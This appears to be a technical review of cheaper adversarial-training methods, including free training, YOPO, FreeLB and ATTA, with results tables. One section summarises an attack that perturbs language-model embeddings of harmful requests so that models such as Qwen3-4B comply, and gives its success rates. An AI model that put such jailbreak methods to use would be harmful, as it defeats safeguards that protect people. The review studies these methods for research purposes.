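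The MNIST test sorted pictures by attacking them, which in practice would use up the computation the method is meant to save. The full method instead sorts them by the spread of the network's predicted probabilities on the clean picture, which the training loss requires anyway. It estimates the size of the resistant group from recent batches. On CIFAR-10 it made TRADES and a related method, MART, 2.2 times as fast with no loss of clean or robust accuracy.

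*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only part of the data, choosing either pictures near the boundary or those that gradient matching identifies as most important for the weight update. It argues that stopping the attack early on individual pictures may leave hard examples too weakly attacked and so limit the robustness that training can reach, which fits the AutoAttack results for friendly training. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) studies whether a picture can be used to estimate how much effort an attack on it will need. Its attacks hide pedestrians from object detectors and are not used in training, but a reliable estimate for classifiers would allow training programs to group pictures that need similar numbers of steps.

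## Free adversarial training, which updates weights and perturbations from one backward pass

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, updates the network's weights at every attack step. PGD training uses each backward pass to update either the perturbation, with the gradient for the pixels, or the network, with the gradient for the weights. Free training computes both gradients in one pass and applies both. It needs about as many passes as ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it matched the robustness of 7-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time.

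### The algorithm

```
1   δ ← 0
2   repeat for N/m epochs:
3       for each minibatch (x, y):
4           repeat m times:
5               run one full pass on x + δ to get
                    g_θ, the gradient of the loss for the weights
                    g_x, the gradient of the loss for the pixels
6               θ ← θ − (learning rate) · g_θ
7               δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, +ε)
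```

Line 1 sets the perturbation to zero once, at the start of training. Line 2 runs N/m epochs, where N is the number of epochs in an ordinary training run. Line 4 is minibatch replay, which trains the network on each batch m times in a row before moving to the next. Without replay, each picture would get a single attack step per visit, and training would move on before using the updated perturbation.

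The pass in line 5 takes little more computation than an ordinary training pass. Backpropagation already computes gradients back to the first layer, so it only has to go one layer further to reach the pixels. Line 6 updates the weights, and line 7 takes an attack step that updates the perturbation for the next replay.

The program never resets δ, so each picture in a new minibatch starts with the perturbation left from the picture in the same position in the previous one. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as a warm start, but it probably works more like a random start, because the two pictures are unrelated. The first of the m weight updates therefore uses a perturbation with no attack steps computed for the current picture, the second uses a perturbation with one such step, and the last uses a perturbation with m − 1. With m = 8, the network trains on perturbations with zero to seven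 such steps, or 3.5 on average.

The step size equals the full perturbation budget, ε, so each value of δ, starting from zero, can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Two steps in the same direction move any value to the edge of the allowed range. An image's inherited perturbation can therefore be replaced quickly, but the search is coarser.

### Counting the passes

For a budget of 200 epochs, the three kinds of training compare as follows:

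| Training | Visits to each picture | Passes per visit | Total passes per picture | Weight updates per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Free, m = 8 | 25 | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| 7-step PGD | 200 | 8 | 1,600 | 200 |

Free training makes as many weight updates as the other two but returns to each picture only 25 times. The total number of passes doesn't depend on m, so a larger m makes the attack stronger without adding computation, but training returns to each picture fewer times.

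### Older weights and less varied data

Free training updates the weights after every attack step, whereas PGD training keeps them fixed during the attack, so each perturbation in free training comes from gradients for slightly older weights. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call this the "stale gradient" problem in *FreeLB* and expect it to matter more when the steps are large. The gradients used for an image's own attack steps are at most m − 1 updates old. Late in training, when the mismatch would do the most harm, it is probably small because the low learning rate hardly changes the weights over that many updates.

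Replay also reduces the variety of the training data. Eight consecutive updates use the same minibatch, and the network may forget what it learned from one minibatch while it trains on the others. Training usually crops and mirrors each image at random on every pass through the data, so 25 passes also produce fewer versions of each image than 200 would.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the effect of replay alone by training networks on clean CIFAR images with different values of m. Clean accuracy fell slightly at small values and drastically at large ones. Even at m = 16, it was still higher than that of networks trained with 7-step PGD.

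### Results on CIFAR

Shafahi and colleagues trained 32-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the 7-step network that Mądry and colleagues had released. The robust accuracies below come from 20-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
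| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

Raising m from 2 to 8 added 13 points of robust accuracy without lengthening the run. Free training with m = 8 had 0.8 points higher robust accuracy than 7-step PGD training, but 1.3 points lower clean accuracy. In a similar test, results varied by only ±0.19 points across five runs with m = 8, but there was only one PGD network for comparison. The two methods look about equally robust here.

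Free training reached 48.03% with a slightly deeper network and larger batches, about the same as YOPO (47.98%), a rival method that shortens the attack's passes.

On CIFAR-100, free training did better than PGD on both measures:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 69.20% | 14.86% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 65.28% | 20.15% | 767 |
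| Free, m = 6 | 64.87% | 23.18% | 791 |
| Free, m = 8 | 62.13% | 25.58% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 59.27% | 24.88% | 776 |
| 2-step PGD | 67.94% | 16.50% | 2,053 |
| 7-step PGD | 59.87% | 22.52% | 5,157 |

With m = 8, the network's accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the 7-step network's on clean images and 3.1 points higher under attack. The 2-step result may be unfairly low. Shafahi and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' code, and if they kept its step size of 2 levels, two steps would cover only half of an 8-level budget.

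### Results on ImageNet

Free training brought ImageNet within reach of a single workstation. With four graphics processors, each ResNet-50 run took less than 50 hours. Xie and colleagues had used 128 processors for 30-step training, although they defended against a different, targeted attack. At a budget of ε = 2/255, Shafahi and colleagues obtained these results:

| m | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
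|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% | 51% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 67% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% | 69% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 69% |

Robust accuracy was highest at m = 4. It seems to have fallen at m = 6 and 8 because the network recognized fewer clean images. Of the images it labeled correctly when clean, it still labeled about the same share correctly under attack at all three settings (last column). Replaying each minibatch more times likely caused the drop, because each increase in m leaves fewer passes over a dataset with 1,000 classes, while a few attack steps already come close to the worst case at such a small perturbation budget.

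At ε = 4/255, free training no longer matched PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, free, m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
| ResNet-50, 2-step PGD | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |
| ResNet-152, free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 7,200 |

The 2-step network had 4.5 points higher robust accuracy and 3.9 points higher clean accuracy, but it took 3.5 times as long to train. Its attack used steps of 2 levels. From a random start, two such steps bring only half of the pixel values to the edge of their range that is better for the attack, so a larger step size might have widened the gap.

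Using some of the saved time to train a larger network nearly closed the gap. Free training of the ResNet-152 took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, but still roughly 30% less time than 2-step training of the ResNet-50. But a larger network needs more computation every time it runs.

### What "free" is relative to

Free training adds no compute over an ordinary training run only if that run has enough epochs to divide by m. At m = 8, a 200-epoch run leaves 25 passes over the training images, while a 10-epoch run would leave one or two.

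Faster schedules therefore help PGD more than they help free training. When Wong and colleagues compared methods under a faster learning-rate schedule, they used 96 epochs for free training, 40 for PGD and 30 for FGSM. If each replay counts as an epoch, free training takes 96 passes per picture, 7-step PGD takes 320 and one-step FGSM takes 60. Free training's advantage over 7-step PGD shrinks from a factor of 8 to about 3.3, and FGSM needs the fewest passes.

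### A smaller gap between training and test pictures

It is surprising that free training can match PGD at all, since most of its updates use weaker perturbations. Part of the explanation may be that PGD training overfits. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs and measured robust accuracy on both training and test pictures:

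| Training | Training pictures | Test pictures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| One step, random start | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

The gap between training and test accuracy was 44 points smaller with m = 8 than with PGD, mostly because training accuracy was 39.5 points lower. Test accuracy was only 4.5 points higher. Free-trained networks also did better against the gradient-free Square Attack and against perturbations made for other networks, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their higher test accuracy.

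Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They use the idea of algorithmic stability, which asks how much the trained network would change if someone replaced a single training picture. If the answer is "very little", the network can't depend much on any one picture, and its accuracy on training and test pictures must be similar. For n training pictures and T weight updates, their upper bounds on the gap grow as

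```
PGD training:    (T/n)^a
free training:   T^b / n
```

where a and b lie between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of epochs, T grows in proportion to n. The bound for PGD then stays the same however much data there is, while the bound for free training shrinks towards zero. The difference arises because the analysis of PGD training assumes a perfect attack. A tiny change in the weights can then move the worst perturbation to a completely different part of the box. In free training the perturbation moves by limited steps, so similar weights lead to similar perturbations.

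The proofs assume a smooth loss, a learning rate that shrinks steadily and a pixel gradient that never vanishes. They also compare only upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that its actual gap is smaller. One-step training poses a more serious problem for the theory, because its bound is about as good as that of free training, yet its measured gap was 42.5 points. Something outside the theory must explain most of the difference, and the small number of separate visits to each picture is an obvious candidate.

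The PGD baseline was also weak because it trained for 200 epochs, well past the point where robust accuracy on test images usually peaks. Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had robust accuracy about five points higher than the best free-trained network here, though the two set-ups differ. Free training appears to resist overfitting, but PGD training stopped at the right time may produce a more robust network.

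Cheng and colleagues applied the same approach to TRADES, updating weights and perturbations together with m = 4. The gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, while robust accuracy on test images hardly changed, at 49.8% compared with 50.4%.

### Adding up the gradients before the update

FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues for language models, avoids stale gradients by holding the weights still during the attack. Text has no pixels to shift, so the attack perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model:

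```
δ ← small random perturbation;  g ← 0
repeat K times:
    run one full pass on X + δ to get g_θ and g_δ
    g ← g + g_θ / K
    δ ← project(δ + α · g_δ / ‖g_δ‖)
θ ← θ − (learning rate) · g
```

Here X is the embeddings, and the projection keeps the overall size of δ within the budget. Each weight update uses the average gradient over all the points the attack passes through, as if each batch were K times larger. With K = 3, those points are the random start and the positions after one and two steps. The update doesn't use the perturbation after the third step, so the model trains on weaker perturbations than it would with 3-step PGD.

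Despite its name, FreeLB requires more computation than ordinary training. It takes K passes per weight update, compared with K + 1 for PGD and one for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and don't reduce the number of epochs to compensate.

They accepted this extra computation to improve accuracy on unaltered text rather than to defend against attackers. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble based on the stronger RoBERTa-large improved from 88.5 to 88.8. On the GLUE development sets, FreeLB also did better than PGD and the original free training, which failed to converge in one of five runs on one task.

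RoBERTa uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each pass, so each attack step would normally run on a different network. Keeping the same parts switched off for all K steps raised the median score on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 87.14 to 88.13.

*RepCL* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later used FreeLB for text classifiers that learn new classes over time. These classifiers retrain on a few saved old examples to avoid forgetting, and the perturbations help prevent overfitting to those examples.

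### Why recycled gradients can destabilize training

Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast AdvProp* that reusing the attack's gradients can cause problems. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked images with separate batch normalization for each, to improve accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. With a 5-step attack, AdvProp takes seven times as many passes as ordinary training.

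Fast AdvProp attacks only 20% of the images, with one step each, so an epoch takes 1.2 times as much compute as in ordinary training. Mei and colleagues cut the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to keep total compute the same as for ordinary training. The pass that computes the attack step also provides a weight gradient, so the network learns from the randomly perturbed starting image as well as the attacked one. This reuse adds training signal but does not reduce the number of passes.

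Their first attempts failed because of batch normalization. Attacks usually use the stored averages, while training uses batch statistics, and reusing the attack's gradients for training made the loss numerically undefined. Using batch statistics for both fixed this, but training accuracy then rose to 88.0% on attacked images and was only 73.3% on clean ones, although attacked images should be harder. The attack and the weight update used the same batch, and the shared statistics let information about the labels leak between its images.

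Mei and colleagues stopped the leak by shuffling the attacked pictures among processors before the training pass, so that each picture was normalized with a different group. This raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%. Mei and colleagues also halved the weight of each pass for attacked pictures, which go through two passes while clean pictures go through one. They rescaled the gradients of the separate normalization layers because each layer processes only part of the data.

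The last two corrections raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.20%, the same as after ordinary training, to 76.53%. The method also lowered the error score on corrupted pictures from 58.5 to 56.4. Mei and colleagues did not test the network against adversarial attacks.

SORA, a one-step method from Teymourian and colleagues, uses the spare pixel gradient from the weight update without replaying batches. It compares this gradient with the one from the attack. If the two agree, the loss is close to linear along the attack's path, and SORA allows longer steps on the next batch; otherwise, it shortens them. Only a running average passes from one batch to the next, so the network can train on new images at every update.

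### Recent use

Free training is still practical when a project needs many robust networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used it in *Defense That Attacks* to train 36 ImageNet architectures, including vision transformers, with m = 4 and ε = 2/255. They then made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. Examples from robust networks reduced the accuracy of other robust networks to 13.16% on average, compared with 48.09% for examples from ordinary networks.

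That finding may partly reflect the training method. Cheng and colleagues observed that perturbations made on free-trained networks transfer better than those made on networks trained with PGD or one-step attacks. Awad and colleagues trained no PGD networks for comparison, and their transfer attack used a budget of 16/255, eight times the training budget.

Awad and colleagues' networks were less robust than the original results would suggest. Their ResNet-50 kept 31.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 2/255, and the best of their 36 networks kept 40.8%. Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 had kept 43.4% under 50-step and 100-step PGD with the same m and ε. One possible reason is that Awad and colleagues used steps of 0.6 levels instead of 2. The three steps available before the last weight update could therefore move a pixel value by at most 1.8 levels, so a perturbation inherited at the wrong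 edge of the allowed range would not get back to zero. They also trained the convolutional networks without random crops or other augmentation and used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop, which may have favoured less robust weights.

Minibatch replay has also spread to data other than images. *DeepTrust* (2025) varied m when training detectors of malicious Android apps, and limited how many features of an app the attack could alter. Most settings barely reduced accuracy on unaltered apps, but with m = 10 and a limit of 75 or 100 features, the detectors missed more than half of the malicious apps, probably because the altered examples no longer resembled real software.

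## Cheaper attacks from partial passes and stored perturbations

Free training uses every full pass for both a weight update and an attack step. Training can also save computation by running some attack steps through only part of the network, or by storing each picture's perturbation and continuing from it in the next epoch. The best-known partial-pass method, YOPO, trained a CIFAR-10 network 5.7 times as fast as 10-step PGD, with about the same robustness. Faster epochs account for only a factor of 2.2, and the rest of the speedup comes from running fewer epochs. Storing perturbations can reduce the attack to one step per epoch, but it can also multiply the memory needed for training.

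### Attacking through the first layer

Zhang and colleagues proposed YOPO ("you only propagate once") in 2019, at about the same time as free training. YOPO splits the network into its first layer, f₀, and everything after it. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is then a product:

```
gradient for the pixels  =  p · ∇f₀(x + δ)
```

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs, and ∇f₀ describes how those outputs change with each pixel value. Computing p takes a full pass, but computing ∇f₀ involves only the first layer, a small part of a deep network. YOPO-m-n computes p once, holds it fixed for n updates of the perturbation, and repeats this m times for each minibatch:

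```
δ ← starting perturbation;  U ← 0
repeat m times:
    p ← gradient of the loss for the first layer's outputs at x + δ   [full pass]
    repeat n times:
        δ ← δ + α · p · ∇f₀(x + δ)                             [first layer only]
    U ← U + gradient of the loss for the weights at x + δ
θ ← θ − (learning rate) · U
```

The published formula omits PGD's sign function and clipping, though the step size of 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments suggests sign steps. Recomputing p before every update would give ordinary PGD. The pass that computes the weight gradient at the end of one round also computes p for the next, so m rounds take about m full passes. YOPO-5-3 updates the perturbation 15 times with about 5 full passes, while 15-step PGD training would need 16 full passes.

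With n = 1, YOPO is nearly the same as free training, except that free training changes the weights after every pass. YOPO waits until the end of the minibatch because of momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths the weight updates. Zhang and colleagues warn that building up momentum over several versions of the same minibatch leads to serious overfitting.

### The argument from control theory

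Zhang and colleagues derived YOPO from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. They treat the layers as time steps. The weights steer the picture towards a low loss, while the attacker shifts its starting point to make the loss high. A classic result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, gives conditions that the best choices must satisfy at each layer. For the attacker, the condition is

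```
δ*  maximizes  p* · f₀(x + δ)  over all δ in the box
```

where p* is the value of p at the optimal weights and perturbation. The only weights that appear directly in this condition are those of the first layer, which is the reason for confining the attack's inner updates to that layer.

However, p* depends on every later layer and on δ* itself. The principle describes the solution once training has found it, and doesn't guarantee that using a value of p computed at another perturbation will lead to that solution. The proof also assumes that every layer is twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks. Holding p fixed during the search is an approximation that needs experimental support.

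### Where the frozen gradient goes wrong

The value of p changes when the perturbation switches ReLU units on or off in later layers, or shifts the predicted probabilities. A frozen p stays exact only if the loss is linear in the first layer's outputs along the attack's path. The error tends to grow with the curvature of the loss and with how far the attack moves before it recomputes p.

The earlier two-pixel loss, a + 0.2b − 0.5ab, shows the effect. Suppose the first layer passes both values on unchanged, and the attack takes steps of 0.5 and recomputes p after every second step:

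| Full passes so far | p | Position after two updates | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.3) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (1, −1) | 1.3 |

The second update raises b even though this now lowers the loss. The next full pass corrects the direction. The attack reaches the maximum with three gradient computations, one fewer than PGD with the same step size. With a single round, the attack would have stopped at (1, 1), the same point as FGSM.

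The inner updates may not count as separate attack steps. If the first layer is linear, ∇f₀ is the same everywhere, so all n updates point in the same direction and amount to one step of size nα. The kinds of networks that Zhang and colleagues used normally begin with a plain convolution, which is linear. If their first layer is only that convolution, YOPO-5-3 is a five-step attack with steps of 6/255, and YOPO-3-5 is a three-step attack with steps of 10/255. Some of YOPO's advantage over PGD with three or five steps could then come from moving the perturbation farther.

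YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both make 15 updates to the perturbation, but YOPO-5-3 recomputes p more often. It reached 47.98% robust accuracy on the Wide ResNet, compared with 43.04% for YOPO-3-5, and 44.72% on the smaller ResNet-18, compared with 38.18%. YOPO-3-5 can move a pixel value by 10 levels before it recomputes p, which is more than the total budget of 8. A stale p is a likely cause of the gap, but YOPO-5-3 also combines five weight gradients in each weight update instead of three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness.

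### Splitting the 5.7-fold speedup

Zhang and colleagues trained the PGD networks for 105 epochs and the YOPO networks for 40:

| Training, Wide ResNet-34 | Epochs | Total minutes | Minutes per epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 105 | 2,713 | 25.8 | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 40 | 476 | 11.9 | 86.70% | 47.98% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 40 | 299 | 7.5 | 87.27% | 43.04% |

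Training with 10-step PGD took 5.7 times as long as with YOPO-5-3, because each epoch took 2.2 times as long and there were 2.6 times as many epochs. If PGD had run for 40 epochs, as YOPO-5-3 did, it would have taken about 1,034 minutes.

YOPO may account for some of the saving in epochs. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on every intermediate perturbation helps the network converge sooner. But they did not report PGD results after 40 epochs, and Wong and colleagues' faster schedule shows that PGD can also work with far fewer epochs. The factor of 2.6 is therefore weak evidence for YOPO itself.

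The times also show that the first-layer updates take little time. Both YOPO versions make 15 of these updates, but YOPO-5-3 makes two more full passes and takes 4.4 minutes longer per epoch, or about 2.2 minutes per extra pass. At that rate, five passes take about 11 of YOPO-5-3's 11.9 minutes. The first-layer updates and all other overhead take the remaining 0.8 minutes, so each update takes at most about 2.5% as long as a full pass.

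TRADES allows a cleaner comparison because all its runs lasted 105 epochs. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 10-step TRADES took 633 minutes and reached 44.50% robust accuracy. A YOPO version with three rounds of four updates took 259 minutes and reached 46.13%. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 87.82% against 86.14%. This version used only the final perturbation for the weight update, because adding up the intermediate gradients didn't help. The 2.4-fold speedup therefore came from partial passes alone, and it was close to the per-epoch speedup for PGD. Two rounds of five updates cut the time to 218 minutes, but robust accuracy fell to 42.48%.

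On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 nearly matched 40-step PGD training, with 96.27% robust accuracy against 96.56%. It reached that level within 250 seconds, while PGD needed more than 1,250. PGD used 41 full passes and YOPO about 5, so the speedup would be about eightfold if only full passes mattered. The measured speedup was probably smaller because the network had only seven layers, so the 50 first-layer updates per minibatch added noticeable computation.

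### Reusing layers between attack steps

YOPO always recomputes the first layer and freezes the rest. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) instead choose which layers to recompute at each attack step. They found that the values inside a ResNet-18 changed less and less from one PGD step to the next, and that some layers settled sooner than others. The changes were smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

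Their attack, Spiking-PGD, measures how much a layer's input a has changed since the previous step:

```
if ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ ≥ ρ:  recompute the layer's output
otherwise:                  reuse the output from the previous step
```

When a stored output is reused, automatic differentiation returns a gradient of zero because the output doesn't depend on the current picture. Hou and colleagues instead approximate the gradient by multiplying the gradient at the stored output by the layer's weights.

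In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the threshold ρ fell from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs, so the attack eventually became ordinary PGD. The best schedule reached a ρ of about 0.027 halfway through. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 but recovered as the attack became more exact. The final network nearly matched a PGD-trained one in clean and robust accuracy, and training it took less than 30% of the computation.

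That figure counts layer operations, not measured time. A reused layer skips its forward computation but still has to pass a gradient back. If the backward work stays the same, skipping 70% of the forward work would reduce the computation in an attack step by only about 35%. Reuse also requires keeping layer inputs and outputs from one step to the next, which ordinary PGD can discard. Some of the benefit may come from using a weak attack early and a strong one late, as delayed adversarial training does without reusing any layers.

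### Predicting the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) remove the backward computation altogether. They fit a linear formula that predicts the input gradient from the values in one of the network's middle layers, so the attack needs only a forward computation up to that layer. They tested it on language models, perturbing the embeddings of harmful requests to make the models comply.

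On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, one-step attacks with predicted gradients were 12 times as fast as FGSM but succeeded about half as often. They produced 4.11 successful attacks per second, compared with 0.65 for exact gradients. Additional steps helped only when the gradients were exact:

| Attack steps | Success rate, exact gradients | Success rate, predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|
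| 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% |

Ciosek and colleagues suggest that prediction errors build up over several steps. This would make the method less useful for adversarial training, where extra steps are meant to correct the direction of earlier ones.

Their experiments attack only trained models, and none trains a model on the resulting examples. Adversarial training changes the weights after every minibatch, so a predictor fitted to the old weights may stop working. In one of their experiments, fitting the predictor took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the attack had to process 1,280 to 2,113 examples before it saved any time overall. With 128 examples per minibatch, the predictor would have to stay accurate for 10 to 17 weight updates to make up for the time spent fitting it.

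### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim avoid the search for a perturbation as well as the input gradient. Their method exploits the structure of ReLU networks. While the same units stay switched on, such a network acts on the picture as a single linear map plus a constant. At each ReLU layer, the method takes the difference between the values after and before the ReLU. It then sends this difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a direction φ in the space of output scores:

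```
φ_ℓ = (remaining layers without ReLUs) applied to (ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ)
```

These directions indicate how the network might amplify small changes. Training adds a random multiple of each φ to the output scores and penalizes the network if its prediction changes. Ordinary backpropagation then updates the weights, but the procedure never computes a gradient with respect to the pixels.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds, the same as PGD training with about 2.8 steps by their fitted formula, and 8.7 times less than 40-step training. They tested the networks with AutoAttack on MNIST. The budget limited the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to a fraction of the picture's own size:

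| Relative budget | No defence | Without input gradients | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasize that their method matches 3-step PGD up to a budget of 0.02, where any defence can add little because an undefended network loses less than one point of accuracy. At larger budgets, 3-step PGD is clearly more robust for almost the same computation per epoch. The gap is wider when the budget limits each pixel separately. At a budget of 0.1 of this kind, their method reaches 70.05% and 3-step PGD reaches 86.47%.

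The last rows show that the method provides real protection, but the tests used only a small network with two convolutional and two linear layers. Johnson and Rim do not claim that it works on larger images. They also chose the best of 25 networks trained from different starting weights, so the time per epoch understates the computation behind the reported result.

### Continuing from the previous epoch

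PGD training starts every attack from a new random point, which wastes computation if the previous epoch's perturbation still fools the network. Zheng and colleagues found in 2020 that perturbations from one epoch usually still fool the network in the following epochs. Their method, ATTA, stores a perturbation for each training image and continues from it in the next epoch, so the perturbation can accumulate the effect of many steps even with one new step per epoch.

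Unlike free training, ATTA keeps each perturbation with the image it was computed for. However, its gradients are older, because with minibatches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, training updates the weights about 390 times between visits to an image, compared with at most seven times within a free-training replay with m = 8.

Random crops and flips make stored perturbations harder to reuse. The usual CIFAR-10 procedure adds a 4-pixel border to each picture, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and mirrors it half the time. This gives 81 crop positions and, with mirroring, 162 versions of each picture. A perturbation stored for one version would line up with the next epoch's version only once in 162 times.

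ATTA therefore keeps the perturbation in the coordinates of the original picture. It applies the same crop and flip to the picture and its stored perturbation, runs the attack, then reverses the crop and flip before saving the result. On average, a random crop contains 87% of the original picture, so about 13% of the stored values are not updated in any given epoch. ATTA also resets the perturbations periodically, because those from early training reflect weights that have since changed a lot.

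Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA reached robustness comparable to PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 12 to 14 times less training time. Fewer attack steps may not explain all of this reduction on CIFAR-10. Even going from ten steps to one cuts the passes per update from 11 to 2, a factor of 5.5, so a twelvefold reduction would have to come partly from fewer epochs or other differences in training, as with YOPO.

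*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) introduces a related method that spreads one multi-step attack over consecutive epochs, taking a single step in each. The design is based on the observations that large steps work well in multi-step training and that the intermediate perturbations are also useful training examples. On CIFAR-10, the method cut training time by up to 76% compared with multi-step training, while test accuracy fell by less than 3.78%. Training was therefore about four times as fast at best, a smaller speedup than ATTA's.

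Both methods lose some of the variety of random starts, which can lead the attack to a different maximum in every epoch. A stored perturbation may stay near the same maximum for a long time, so the network gets less training against the others. ATTA's resets should reduce this risk.

### Shared and prior-guided starts

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on many pictures, so the program needs to store only one or a few patterns instead of one for every picture. Because a shared pattern isn't tailored to each picture, FGSM-UAP uses it only as a starting point and then takes an FGSM step computed for that picture.

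FGSM-PGI, where PGI stands for prior-guided initialization, starts from information about earlier gradients that it has accumulated during training. The start is specific to each picture, which takes far more memory. Pan and Yao measured both methods on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Seconds | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 2.54 |
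| Multi-step PGD | 6,954 | 1.30 |

Both methods took about 30% longer than plain FGSM but less than 40% as long as PGD. FGSM-PGI's accuracy under AutoAttack was within one percentage point of that of PGD with weight averaging. The universal start added almost nothing to peak memory, while the prior-guided start nearly doubled it.

On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.57 gigabytes of memory, while plain one-step training used 4.56. The stored data explains the increase. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so storing one 32-bit number per value takes about 0.6 gigabytes. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many pictures with four times as many values each, so one copy takes 4.9 gigabytes. The measured increases equal about two copies on CIFAR-10 and nearly three on Tiny-ImageNet, so the program probably stores more than the perturbation.

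By the same arithmetic, one copy of the perturbations for the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images of 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 770 gigabytes. Storing each value in a single byte would reduce this to about 190 gigabytes, still more than most graphics processors hold. The program could keep the perturbations in ordinary memory or on disk, but would then have to move each one to the processor and back once per epoch. Random crops on ImageNet also change the image's scale, so a stored perturbation would need resizing as well as shifting.

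### A persistent attack in interpretability research

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stored attack for a different purpose. They split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts to find which ones the model uses for a given text. Removing any combination of the parts that are unimportant for that text should not change the model's output.

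Testing every combination would take far too many passes, so an attack searches for the most harmful one. Each part gets a multiplier

```
multiplier = g + (1 − g) · r,   with r between 0 and 1
```

where g is the part's estimated importance and the attack chooses r. An essential part has g = 1, so the attack can't weaken it. A part with g = 0 can have any multiplier from 0 to 1. The search has the same form as the inner maximization for pictures, with r in place of the pixel perturbation and clipping to keep it in range.

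During training, the attack keeps its values of r from one batch to the next and takes three steps on each batch. Two steps use their own passes, and the third reuses the pass that updates the decomposition, much as free training does. Each position in the batch has its own r, but the text at that position changes with every batch, so the attack starts from values it found for unrelated text, as free training does when it moves to new pictures. The attack takes 1.2 million steps over 400,000 training batches.

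For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues restart the attack on every batch, give it more steps and use the same r for the whole batch. They explain that continuous updating is efficient, but that the decomposition might learn to trap the attack at a local maximum. The training loss would then stay low even though much more harmful combinations existed elsewhere.

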